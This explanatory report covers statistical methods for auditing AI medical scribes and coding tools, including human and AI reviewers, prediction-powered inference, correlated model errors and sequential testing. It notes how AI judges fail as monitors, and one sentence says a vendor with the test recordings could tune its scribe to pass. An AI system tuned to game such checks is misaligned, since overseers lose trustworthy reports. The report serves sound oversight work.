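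The main fault was the fixed sequence of steps. When Yock and colleagues let the same model search the official coding references freely, it scored 28 to 36 percent on the injury codes. The fixed sequence was unlikely to find the companion codes that the guidelines require, such as the code for where an accident happened. These errors share a cause, and random samples can easily understate such errors. If 2 percent of a hospital's records involve injuries, an auditor who reads 100 records will see about two injury records. She also has to look for missing codes, because checking only the codes on the claim would find nothing wrong.

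Older results are a poor guide to current tools. In *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026) got F1 scores below 2 percent from three small open-source language models that had no special training. The newer models that Yock and colleagues tested do far better but still fall well short of perfect agreement with the human coders.

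Many hospitals use AI to suggest codes to a human coder. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 13-week randomized trial with ten certified coders in Taiwan, reported in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*. With AI help, the coders worked faster and were about as accurate as before. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) cites a Scandinavian trial with a similar result. Coders in that trial needed 46 percent less time for longer texts, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Neither trial shows what would happen if a hospital removed the coders.

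### When the experts disagree

All these scores treat one coder's answer as the truth. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, tested that assumption at Amazon by comparing the codes that two teams had given the same 110 notes. The teams agreed on 73 percent of all the codes that either had used. After clinical coders audited the codes and removed the indefensible ones, agreement rose only to 77 percent, so most of the disagreement was between defensible codes. For one patient, the auditor accepted all four codes even though the teams had none in common.

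Shing and colleagues attribute part of the gap to coding style, such as whether to code every condition in the record or only those treated that day. When they gave a model a description of the local style, its average F1 rose from 42 to 56 percent on 1,093 records. The model's medical knowledge had not changed, so the first score had counted differences in style as errors.

Style doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Agreement of 73 percent between two sets of codes corresponds to an F1 of about 84 percent. On notes from the same collection, the model reached an F1 of only 66 to 70 percent, even with the style description. The remaining gap probably includes real mistakes and habits that the description did not capture.

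Other comparisons also find substantial disagreement:

- Nassar, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models*, report that an expert at the software company Oracle disagreed with professional coders about the billing code for 65 of 117 visits, or 56 percent.
- In *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment*, physicians and a billing auditor agreed on 69 percent of 150 charts.
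- Chen and colleagues cite agreement of 60 to 80 percent between coders on complex cases, and coding error rates of 3 to 30 percent.

The Oracle expert also helped refine the company's coding tool and supplied the answers for its final test. The tool may therefore have learned that expert's style, and its score could fall at a hospital with different coding habits.

Judgments about notes are no more consistent. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians decided whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Detailed instructions may help. Anderson's two raters first practiced on two cases, and their harm scores were within one point of each other for 98 percent of the key facts. But counting scores one point apart as agreement is generous on a scale with only a few steps.

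### When reviewers err more often than the tool

Disagreement of this size makes it nearly impossible to confirm a very low error rate by ordinary review. Let p be the true share of wrong notes, s the share of wrong notes that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct notes that they wrongly flag. The audit will then report an error rate of

p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong notes and wrongly flag 3 percent of the correct ones. For 10,000 reviewed notes, the formula gives:

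| True error rate | Wrong notes caught | Correct notes flagged | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 300 | 3.1% |
| 1% | 80 | 297 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 800 | 270 | 10.7% |

When the true error rate is 10 percent, the reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out and the reported rate is nearly right. When the true rate is 0.1 percent, the reported rate is about 30 times too high, and only one in 38 flags is a real error. If the true rate rose tenfold from there, to 1 percent, the reported rate would rise by less than a quarter.

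A larger sample would help little here. To distinguish a tool with an error rate of 0.1 percent from a perfect one, the hospital would need about 300,000 reviews and would have to know the false-flag rate exactly. If it knew only that the false-flag rate was between 2 and 4 percent, a reported error rate of 3.1 percent would fit any true error rate from zero to about 1.4 percent.

Reviewing the flagged notes again helps more. If a second reviewer of the same quality rereads the 308 flagged notes in the second row and makes independent mistakes, about 15 flags will remain, and six of them will be real errors. However, two coders trained at the same hospital may share a style and wrongly flag the same records. The hospital can reduce this problem by defining an error narrowly, for instance as a code that no competent coder would defend, or a drug dose that differs from the one on the recording.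 The second review also recovers none of the errors that the first reviewer missed.

### What clinicians catch

A hospital that relies on its clinicians to correct AI drafts needs to know how many errors they miss. *From authoring to editing*, an article on training young doctors to use AI scribes, points out that studies of these scribes in practice have measured time and workload rather than whether clinicians catch the errors.

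The closest evidence comes from related tools and is discouraging. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found errors in 4.8 to 71 percent of signed notes made with ambient dictation. In another study they cite, clinically significant errors remained after both a professional transcriptionist and a physician had reviewed the text. In a simulation, clinicians often missed important errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. None of these studies measured how many errors clinicians catch in notes from current AI scribes, but they give no reason to assume that clinicians remove nearly all errors before signing.

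Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. Any cardiologist would notice the plant-care error, but not necessarily a missing allergy. Biro and colleagues explain that a clinician can recognize a wrong statement on the page but has to remember what was left out. That gets harder after seeing several more patients. Omissions made up 83 percent of the errors by one scribe in Biro's study and 54 percent by the other, and 76 percent of the errors in Anderson's study.

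Some hospitals may look at how many drafts clinicians sign without changes. Clinicians signed 15 percent of 960 notes unchanged at Davis and 21 percent of 494 in Hawaii. Neither rate shows that the clinicians were careless. The Davis physicians found nothing wrong with 68 percent of the drafts they rated, so they could have left 15 percent unchanged and still corrected every error.

Whether serious errors are rare in signed notes depends largely on how many clinicians catch in the drafts. If 5.3 percent of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 90 percent of them, a health system with five million notes a year will sign about 27,000 notes with a serious error. For only one signed note in 10,000 to contain one, clinicians would have to catch 99.8 percent. The 5.3 percent comes from volunteers who rated their own notes in 2024, so it may not apply to a newer scribe. But even if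 only a tenth as many drafts had serious errors, clinicians would still have to catch 98 percent.

A small study can't confirm catch rates that high. The Davis physicians identified 19 drafts with serious errors. Even if a follow-up had shown that they corrected all 19, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on their catch rate would have been only 85 percent.

### Notes without a recording

GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. Without them, an auditor can check whether the code matches the note, but not whether the note matches what happened at the visit. If the note describes an examination that never took place, the code for it will look correct.

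Even when a vendor keeps recordings, it may delete them before an audit. In Harvey and colleagues' study, the vendor stored recordings and transcripts for 30 days. An auditor who drew a sample at the end of a quarter could fully review only the notes from its last month, and would find no evidence of a flaw that the vendor had fixed in the second month. Medicare's audits often come years after the visit. A hospital can avoid this problem by selecting visits at random as they happen and keeping those recordings until a reviewer has used them, if patients consent and the vendor allows it.

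A sound recording is also an incomplete account of the visit. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports a test of a scribe on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medications. The scribe recorded 98 percent of the details correctly with video and 81 percent with sound alone. For the strength and form of the drug, which people often show on a package without reading aloud, accuracy was 97 percent with video and 28 percent with sound alone. An auditor with only the sound would have the same difficulty and might approve a note that leaves out the drug's strength.

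Visits with an interpreter raise a similar problem. If a patient says in Spanish that their throat itches and the interpreter says that it burns, a note of "burning" matches the English on the recording, and only an auditor who understands the Spanish will find the error.

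## Experiments with AI models as reviewers

People can read only a sample of the notes an AI scribe drafts, but an AI reviewer, a model that judges whether another model's output is correct, can read them all. Because the AI reviewer makes mistakes, a hospital still needs people to judge a random sample, at least to find out how often the AI reviewer is wrong.

### Reading every note

Suppose a health system produces a million notes, of which 1,000 contain a serious error. An AI reviewer catches 90 percent of the bad notes and clears 98 percent of the good ones.

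| | Bad notes | Good notes | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Cleared | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |

Only about 4 percent of the AI reviewer's flags are correct. It wrongly flags just one good note in 50, but there are 999 good notes for every bad one.

The flags are still very useful for finding bad notes. At five minutes each, people could check all 20,880 flagged notes in 1,740 hours and would find 900 bad ones. A random sample of 20,880 notes would contain about 21 bad ones.

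They are much less useful for counting bad notes. If the number of bad notes doubled to 2,000, the flags would rise by only 4 percent, to 21,760. A slight change in writing style that raised the share of good notes flagged from 2.0 to 2.1 percent would add more flags than that. Checking every flag would still miss the 100 bad notes that the AI reviewer cleared. In an elusion test, people would have to read about 29,000 of the cleared notes for a 95 percent chance of finding even one bad note.

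### Correcting the flag rate

If the hospital knows how often the AI reviewer is wrong, it can work back from the flag rate to the true error rate. As with human reviewers, the flag rate r equals ps + (1 − p)f, where p is the share of notes that are bad, s the share of bad notes caught and f the share of good notes wrongly flagged. Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (2.088% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.1%, which is exactly right. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that judge other models, and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and f.

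When errors are rare, the result depends almost entirely on f. With 20,880 flags, small changes in the assumed rates give these estimates:

| Assumed catch rate (s) | Assumed false-flag rate (f) | Estimated bad notes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 2.0% | 1,130 |
| 90% | 1.9% | 2,130 |
| 90% | 2.1% | −140 |

An error of ten percentage points in the catch rate hardly changes the estimate, but an error of a tenth of a point in the false-flag rate doubles it or makes it negative. People would have to judge about 75,000 good notes to measure the false-flag rate that precisely. If 10 percent of the notes were bad, using a false-flag rate of 1.9 instead of 2.0 percent would only move the estimate from 10.0 to 10.1 percent.

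A hospital with enough people to judge notes could therefore skip the AI reviewer and estimate the error rate from their judgments alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when that makes better use of the same number of human reviews, assuming AI reviews are free and unlimited. For an AI reviewer that is equally accurate on good and bad notes, their formula implies that the correction never gives a better estimate than human review alone if the AI reviewer is right less than about 85 percent of the time. If it is right 98 percent of the time, the correction helps only when more than about 2.2 percent of the notes are bad.

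They also tested seven language models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. None was accurate enough to beat human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The quality of an AI reviewer depends on the task, so a hospital can't rely on error rates from a vendor's test on other material.

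### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another way to combine the two kinds of review in 2023, which they called prediction-powered inference. It doesn't require separate estimates of s and f. Suppose the same AI reviewer reads a million notes from a much worse scribe, with about 10 percent bad notes:

1. The AI reviewer judges all the notes and flags 10.8 percent of them.
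2. The hospital draws 1,000 notes at random, and people judge these without seeing the flags. They find 103 bad notes.
3. The AI reviewer flagged 112 of the same 1,000 notes. On average, its result for them is too high by (112 − 103) / 1,000, or 0.9 percentage points.
4. The hospital subtracts this from the AI reviewer's result for all the notes, which gives 10.8 − 0.9 = 9.9 percent.

Human review alone would have given an estimate of 10.3 percent. The AI reviewer flagged 11.2 percent of the sample but only 10.8 percent of all notes, so the sample probably contained slightly too many bad notes by chance, which the method corrects for.

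Prediction-powered inference also narrows the 95 percent interval, from plus or minus about 1.9 percentage points with human review alone to about 1.0. The interval is narrower because the only uncertainty left is in the average disagreement between people and the AI reviewer, and they agree on 97 percent of the notes. A very poor AI reviewer would widen the interval, but the estimate would still be right on average.

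The interval can even become wider than with human review alone. A refined version avoids this by multiplying the AI reviewer's results by a weight before using them. A weight of 1 gives the method above, and a weight of 0 ignores the AI reviewer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best weight for yes-or-no judgments when the AI reviewer reads far more notes than people do. This weight is the share of bad notes among the flagged ones minus the share among the cleared ones. In this example, it is 83 percent minus 1 percent, or 0.82.

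For the better scribe, with 1,000 bad notes in a million, the best weight is only 4 percent. Flags on this scribe's notes predict bad notes so poorly that the method barely uses them.

### When it saves human reviews

The saving depends on how closely the AI reviewer's judgments follow those of people. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the rule of thumb is that the share of human reviews saved equals the squared correlation between the two. For yes-or-no judgments, this is

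p(1 − p)(s − f)² / (r(1 − r))

The table applies the formulas to an AI reviewer that catches 90 percent of bad notes and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones. It gives the number of human reviews each method needs to match the precision of 100 human reviews in a plain random sample.

| Share of notes that are bad | Corrected flag rate | Prediction-powered, unweighted | Prediction-powered, best weight |
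|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 31 | 28 |
| 1% | 265 | 207 | 73 |
| 0.1% | 2,540 | 1,970 | 96 |

The AI reviewer saves almost three-quarters of the human work when one note in ten is bad, but when one in 1,000 is bad, it saves only 4 percent with the best weight. At that lower rate, the unweighted method takes about 20 times as much human work as a plain sample, and the corrected flag rate takes about 25 times as much.

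A better AI reviewer would change this only if it made far fewer false flags. At the lowest error rate in the table, a reviewer that wrongly flagged one good note in 1,000 would save 43 percent of the human reviews, and one that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would save 81 percent. A reviewer that caught every bad note but still wrongly flagged 2 percent of the good ones would save only about 5 percent.

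The best weight also has to be estimated from the data, which is difficult with a small human sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports earlier research in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than human review alone when there were very few human judgments. The software it describes therefore requires at least 15, which is far too few when errors are rare. If one note in 1,000 is bad, even a sample of 1,000 human reviews has a 37 percent chance of including no bad notes. The estimated weight is then zero, and the method gives an error rate of zero plus or minus zero, with the same false certainty as the usual formula when a sample contains no errors.

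### The factor of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that an AI reviewer can at most double the effective size of a random sample of human reviews if its judgments are right no more often than the output it judges. This limit applies to any unbiased method of combining the AI and human reviews, however many records the AI reviewer reads.

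A scribe that gets 99.9 percent of its notes right is therefore hard to audit with AI. The AI reviewer in the example judges 98 percent of notes correctly, so the factor-of-two limit applies, and the actual gain is far smaller. Overall agreement with people is a poor guide to this gain, because an AI reviewer that approved every note would agree with perfect human reviewers 99.9 percent of the time but save them no work.

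The limit loosens as the AI reviewer improves. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes as the scribe, each human review could be worth up to 20. That is plausible for tasks where checking is much easier than doing, such as confirming that a drug dose in the note matches a clear statement in the transcript. It is less plausible for billing codes, where the AI reviewer has to make much the same judgment as the coding tool.

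In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the model. A stronger AI reviewer can exceed the limit only if it is more accurate than the scribe, and scribes are improving too.

AI judges did not reduce the need for human votes in a test by Chen, Lu and colleagues. The researchers used three sets of 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same pairs of answers. They then gave each method the human votes for a random tenth of the pairs, repeating this 1,000 times. For some sets, the 90 percent interval from the AI judgments alone never contained the true result. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight contained it about 90 percent of the time, with intervals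 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the corrected flag rate. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given narrower intervals, of about 23 to 26 points.

A hospital may care more about the difference between two scribes than about the error rate of either. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts the method to such comparisons and tests it on machine translation. The saving again equals a squared correlation, here between the difference in the AI reviewer's scores for two versions of a text and the difference in people's scores. A hospital could use this approach if it ran both scribes on the same recordings. If the AI reviewer were too strict by the same amount on every note, the excess would cancel out.

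Researchers have run most of these tests on chatbot answers, translations and exam questions, where errors or disagreements are far more common than one in 1,000. For clinical notes, Fox and colleagues found that an AI model's verdicts depended heavily on how strict its instructions were. A hospital that rewrites its AI reviewer's instructions should therefore measure the reviewer's mistakes again.

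### When the scribe changes

Measuring the AI reviewer's mistakes takes human work. Whether one measurement can be reused for later releases of the scribe depends on the method.

Suppose people measured the AI reviewer on a release with 10 percent bad notes and found its flag rate 0.8 percentage points too high. The next release has only 5 percent bad notes, and the AI reviewer flags 6.4 percent. Subtracting the old 0.8 points gives 5.6 percent, which is too high because the AI reviewer now has more good notes to flag wrongly. The corrected flag rate, (6.4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), gives the correct 5 percent. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction because it remains valid when the share of bad notes changes, as long as the AI reviewer's catch rate (90 percent here) and false-flag rate (2 percent) stay the same.

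The AI reviewer's error rates may not stay the same. If the new release writes longer notes and the reviewer wrongly flags 4 percent of the good ones, the flag rate rises to 8.3 percent and the correction gives 7.2 percent instead of the true 5 percent. The hospital would think the new release was much worse than it is.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. Fiedler had two AI models judge exam answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and measured each judge's quality as s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction that used the same error rates for both smaller models picked the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. In simulations where the judge's quality differed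 widely between the two models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

Fresh human reviews of each release avoid the problem for both methods. The hospital can also use these reviews to check whether the AI reviewer's error rates have changed, and reuse the old figures only if they haven't. For rare errors, though, a small check can't detect the differences that matter, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-flag rate is enough to double the estimate.

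### Do models make the same mistakes?

The hospital could try to remove false flags by adding a second AI reviewer and having people check only the notes that both flag. How well this works depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. The table is based on the same million notes, 1,000 of them bad, and on the assumption that each AI reviewer catches 90 percent of the bad notes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones.

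| | Bad notes flagged | Good notes flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | 810 | 400 | 67% |
| Both, with mistakes correlated at 0.5 | 855 | 10,190 | 8% |

If the two AI reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, adding the second reviewer cuts an unmanageable list to one that two people could check in a little over a week, but if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, it only halves the list.

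Engineers once hoped to make software safer in a similar way, by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the idea with 27 independently written versions of one program and a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in language models. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam questions and of 349 models to 12,032 harder ones. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In the second set, where most questions had ten choices,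 they agreed 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when different companies had built them. It therefore makes sense to buy the AI reviewer and the scribe from different vendors, but that doesn't make their mistakes independent.

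Kim and colleagues then used one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself. Dorner and colleagues show that the ranking can reverse completely. If several models are right whenever the judge is right, and some of them are also right on other questions, the most accurate model disagrees with the judge most often and comes last. A hospital that uses an older AI reviewer to compare new scribes could rank them in the wrong order for the same reason.

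### Shared flaws or hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expected. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models answer every easy question correctly and, independently of each other, half of the hard ones. Each is right 75 percent of the time. A researcher who knows only that figure expects both to be wrong on about 6 percent of the questions (0.25 × 0.25). In fact, both are wrong on 12.5 percent, although neither has influenced the other and they share no flaw.

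Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two sets of exam answers, adjusting for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each wrong answer. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models fail independently, because the researchers had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a flaw, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the method found almost no excess agreement among them. As they added models from other companies, the same OpenAI models began to look correlated. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

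Whether or not a shared flaw explains why two AI reviewers make the same mistakes, the same number of errors slip past them. In the example of easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on the same question twice as often as multiplying their separate error rates predicts. An auditor should instead measure how often the AI reviewers fail together on notes that people have judged.

The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. If models miss an omitted allergy because the patient mumbled, a third model will probably miss it too, and the hospital needs a better microphone or a person who knows the patient. If they miss it because they learned from the same data, a model trained on other data may catch it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical example of the second case. If a small group of people happens to be missing from the training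 data, every model trained on that data can fail on the whole group, however accurate it is on everyone else. Either cause could explain the key facts on which all five scribes failed in Anderson and colleagues' study.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasts, seems at first to provide stronger evidence. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of events in 568 resolved questions from a forecasting website. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models act like "a single oracle with noise".

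But the way Spiro measures errors produces high correlations by itself. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Any two forecasters who say 50 percent are therefore both wrong by 0.5 in the same direction. If half of the events happen and two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of the events and each other, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.86. The figures for the three models are therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw.

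Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so asking a second or third model would not have removed that bias. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different biases.

### Choosing records by confidence

Autonomous coding tools often send their lowest-confidence records to human coders. This saves work only if the tool's confidence is lower when it is wrong. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, 2026) tested whether this holds for the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and lets app developers use. They asked it factual questions and had it give a confidence level for each answer.

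One small model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 percent, but 68 percent of its answers were confident and wrong. A standard score for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin flip would score 0.5. The model scored 0.47, and three other small models scored between 0.47 and 0.52.

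The wording of the answers was little help in spotting errors either. Pandey and colleagues compared 858 right and 2,161 wrong answers the model had given with high confidence, using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and readability. A program that used all 15 to guess which answers were right scored only 0.55. If AI scribes behave in the same way, a clinician has little reason to trust a fluent note more than a clumsy one.

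The researchers got better results by having the model answer each question five times and checking whether the answers agreed. Agreement scored 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematical ones. When the model withheld inconsistent answers to factual questions, the share of its answers that were right rose from 43 to 83 percent, but it answered only 28 percent of the questions.

These figures come from a model with about three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and larger models' confidence may be a better guide to their errors. But a hospital can't assume that a coding tool's confidence is informative just because the tool displays it. Suppose people review the 10 percent of records with the lowest confidence. If confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors, they will find 10 percent of the errors. If the score is between 0.75 and 0.79, and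 the confidence values of right and wrong records both follow bell curves, they will find roughly 40 percent and miss the other 60 percent, which will be in records that nobody reviews.

Agreement between repeated answers also fails to reveal errors that share a cause. The scribe that turns micrograms into milligrams will do so all five times, and the agreement will make the note look safe. A hospital that uses confidence or agreement to choose which records to review must therefore still run an elusion test on the records that look certain, and repeat it for every new release.

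## Tests of sampling designs for rare and clustered failures

When errors are rare, nearly all the notes in a simple random sample are correct. An auditor can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling risky notes more heavily, by timing her samples to cover new releases, or by testing the reviewers and the AI system directly. Each approach misses some failures, so a hospital will need several.

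### Sampling risky notes more heavily

Suppose a health system produces a million notes, of which 1,000 contain a serious error. A risk score marks 20,000 notes as high-risk because, for example, the patient was a child or the doctor changed a medication. These notes contain 800 of the errors. A simple random sample of 1,000 notes would contain about one error. If the auditor instead treats the two groups as strata and draws 500 notes from each, she can expect to find about 20.

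As in any stratified sample, each reviewed note counts for as many notes as it represents, which is 20,000 / 500 = 40 in the high-risk stratum and 980,000 / 500 = 1,960 in the low-risk one. If she finds 20 high-risk errors and no low-risk ones, her estimate is

20 × 40 + 0 × 1,960 = 800

In about one audit in ten, the low-risk sample will contain an error, and the estimate will rise to roughly 2,760. Over many audits the estimates average 1,000, so the weighting is unbiased, but the estimate from a single audit will usually be too low.

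The 500 sampled low-risk notes contained no errors, but by the rule of three, the low-risk stratum could still contain up to about 5,900, roughly seven times as many as the high-risk stratum contains. The sample therefore can't confirm that the risk score puts most of the errors in the high-risk group.

How the auditor should split her reviews depends on what she wants from them:

| High-risk and low-risk notes reviewed | Errors she can expect to find | Standard error of the estimated total |
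|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 220 and 780 | 9 | 570 |
| 500 and 500 | 20 | 650 |
| 900 and 100 | 36 | 1,400 |

The split of 220 and 780 gives the most precise total. It follows Neyman allocation, which sets each stratum's share of the reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. An auditor who mainly wants to find errors to correct and trace would move more reviews to the high-risk stratum, which would make the total less precise.

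### Testing each release

A risk score built on past errors may not predict the errors of a new release, so the hospital needs a fresh sample after every change. In the earlier example, a sample of 50 notes was enough to detect a release that caused errors in one note in ten. But the hospital can only draw a fresh sample if it knows about the change, and vendors do not always announce changes.

Fixed test recordings help detect unannounced changes to the scribe. The hospital could keep 40 recordings of scripted visits, each with a list of facts that the note must contain, and have the scribe draft notes from them every night. A program would check each note for the listed facts. If a faulty update makes the scribe omit allergies from 20 percent of notes, and 20 of the recordings mention an allergy, the first night's run has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one omission. Staff don't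 have to read any notes until the program finds an omission.

The hospital can also test for change without a list of correct facts. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a method that needs only the system's outputs. Applied to a scribe, it would work like this:

1. The hospital collects several drafts of the same visit from before a suspected change and the same number from after it.
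2. A program scores how similar in meaning the old drafts are to each other, and how similar they are to the new ones.
3. The program shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

With five old and five new drafts, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so even a result that looks like a complete change could occur by chance one time in 252. If the hospital tested 40 recordings every night and used that probability as its alarm threshold, it would average more than one false alarm a week. It therefore needs more drafts of each visit and a stricter threshold.

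This test detects changes for better or worse, but it could miss a dangerous one-word change, such as "milligrams" for "micrograms", because the two drafts would still be very similar. The list of facts would catch that error only if a recording mentions a dose in micrograms. The hospital should keep the recordings secret, since a vendor that had them could tune the scribe to pass.

### Checking results as they arrive

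A hospital that reviews some notes every day will want to check the running total daily, but repeated checks with ordinary tests cause false alarms. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), a paper on ranking AI models, simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times along the way. Methods designed for a single check at a nominal error level of 5 percent wrongly ranked one model above another in 30 to 51 percent of the runs. With a single planned check, the same methods made this error in less than 5 percent of the runs.

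Statisticians avoid this problem with a form of betting. Suppose the hospital tolerates errors in 4 percent of high-risk notes and worries that the rate may have risen to 10 percent. It opens an imaginary account with $1 and updates it after every review:

- If the note is wrong, it multiplies the balance by 10 / 4 = 2.5.
- If the note is right, it multiplies the balance by 90 / 96 = 0.9375.

If the true rate is 4 percent, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.04 × 2.5 + 0.96 × 0.9375 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the balance in a fair game has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. The hospital can therefore check the balance after every note and raise the alarm if it reaches $20. Reaching $20 takes about 100 reviews on average if the true rate is 10 percent, and about 25 if it is 20 percent.

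The hospital gets a confidence sequence by running such an account against every possible error rate and discarding the rates whose accounts have reached $20. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define this as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid over unlimited time. An ordinary 95 percent interval is valid only at one planned sample size, whereas with a confidence sequence there is a 95 percent chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate.

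Auditors can then stop whenever they have enough evidence. In the election audits of *RiLACS* (2021), officials keep drawing ballots until every value in the interval is consistent with the reported result, then certify it. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to company accounts, where the auditor stops once she knows the misstated share of the money precisely enough. She can use an AI system's risk scores to decide which transactions to draw. If she doesn't know how good the scores are, she can draw transactions by size and use the scores only to adjust the estimate. The method then learns to give no weight to useless scores. The paper's tests used invented transactions.

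An audit that can stop at any time needs more reviews than one that checks its results once, at a planned point. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed about 870 human votes from Chatbot Arena to get an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. For a single planned check, the usual 95 percent formula requires fewer than 400. Their method gives a record a higher chance of human review when the AI judgments leave more doubt about what the human judgment would be. The chance never falls below a fixed minimum, and a reviewed record that had a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times.

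*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses betting accounts to decide whether an update made a model better, worse or neither. Each question scores 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. An AI judge predicts the scores, and people check selected ones until there is enough evidence to decide. In simulations with 3,000 questions and a tolerance of five percentage points, the method needed 23 to 159 human checks when the two versions gave the same answer to 85 percent of the questions, and 128 to 1,535 when every answer differed. Notes from two releases will nearly always differ in wording, so the higher range is the better guide for a hospital.

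Zhou and colleagues also tried Neyman allocation, which rarely selects questions on which the AI judge is confident. It needed 6.5 times as many checks as their own design on average, even though the judge's probabilities were right. If a question had a one in 1,000 chance of selection, a surprise there would count 1,000 times and could bankrupt the account, so every bet has to stay small even if no surprise ever comes. In the hardest case, a more accurate judge raised the number of checks from 1,426 to 2,743. Their own design sets a higher minimum chance of selection for questions where the judge could be most wrong. Plain random selection, with the AI judgments used only to correct the estimate, needed 16 percent more checks than this design, so a hospital without a statistician loses little by choosing at random.

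Betting accounts are also slower to raise an alarm if the scribe gets worse after performing acceptably. After 200 reviews at the tolerated rate of 4 percent, a typical account has shrunk to less than a cent. If a bad release then raises the rate to 10 percent, the alarm takes about 250 more reviews, compared with 100 for a new account. The hospital should therefore open a new account with every release, and also at regular intervals because it may not hear of every release.

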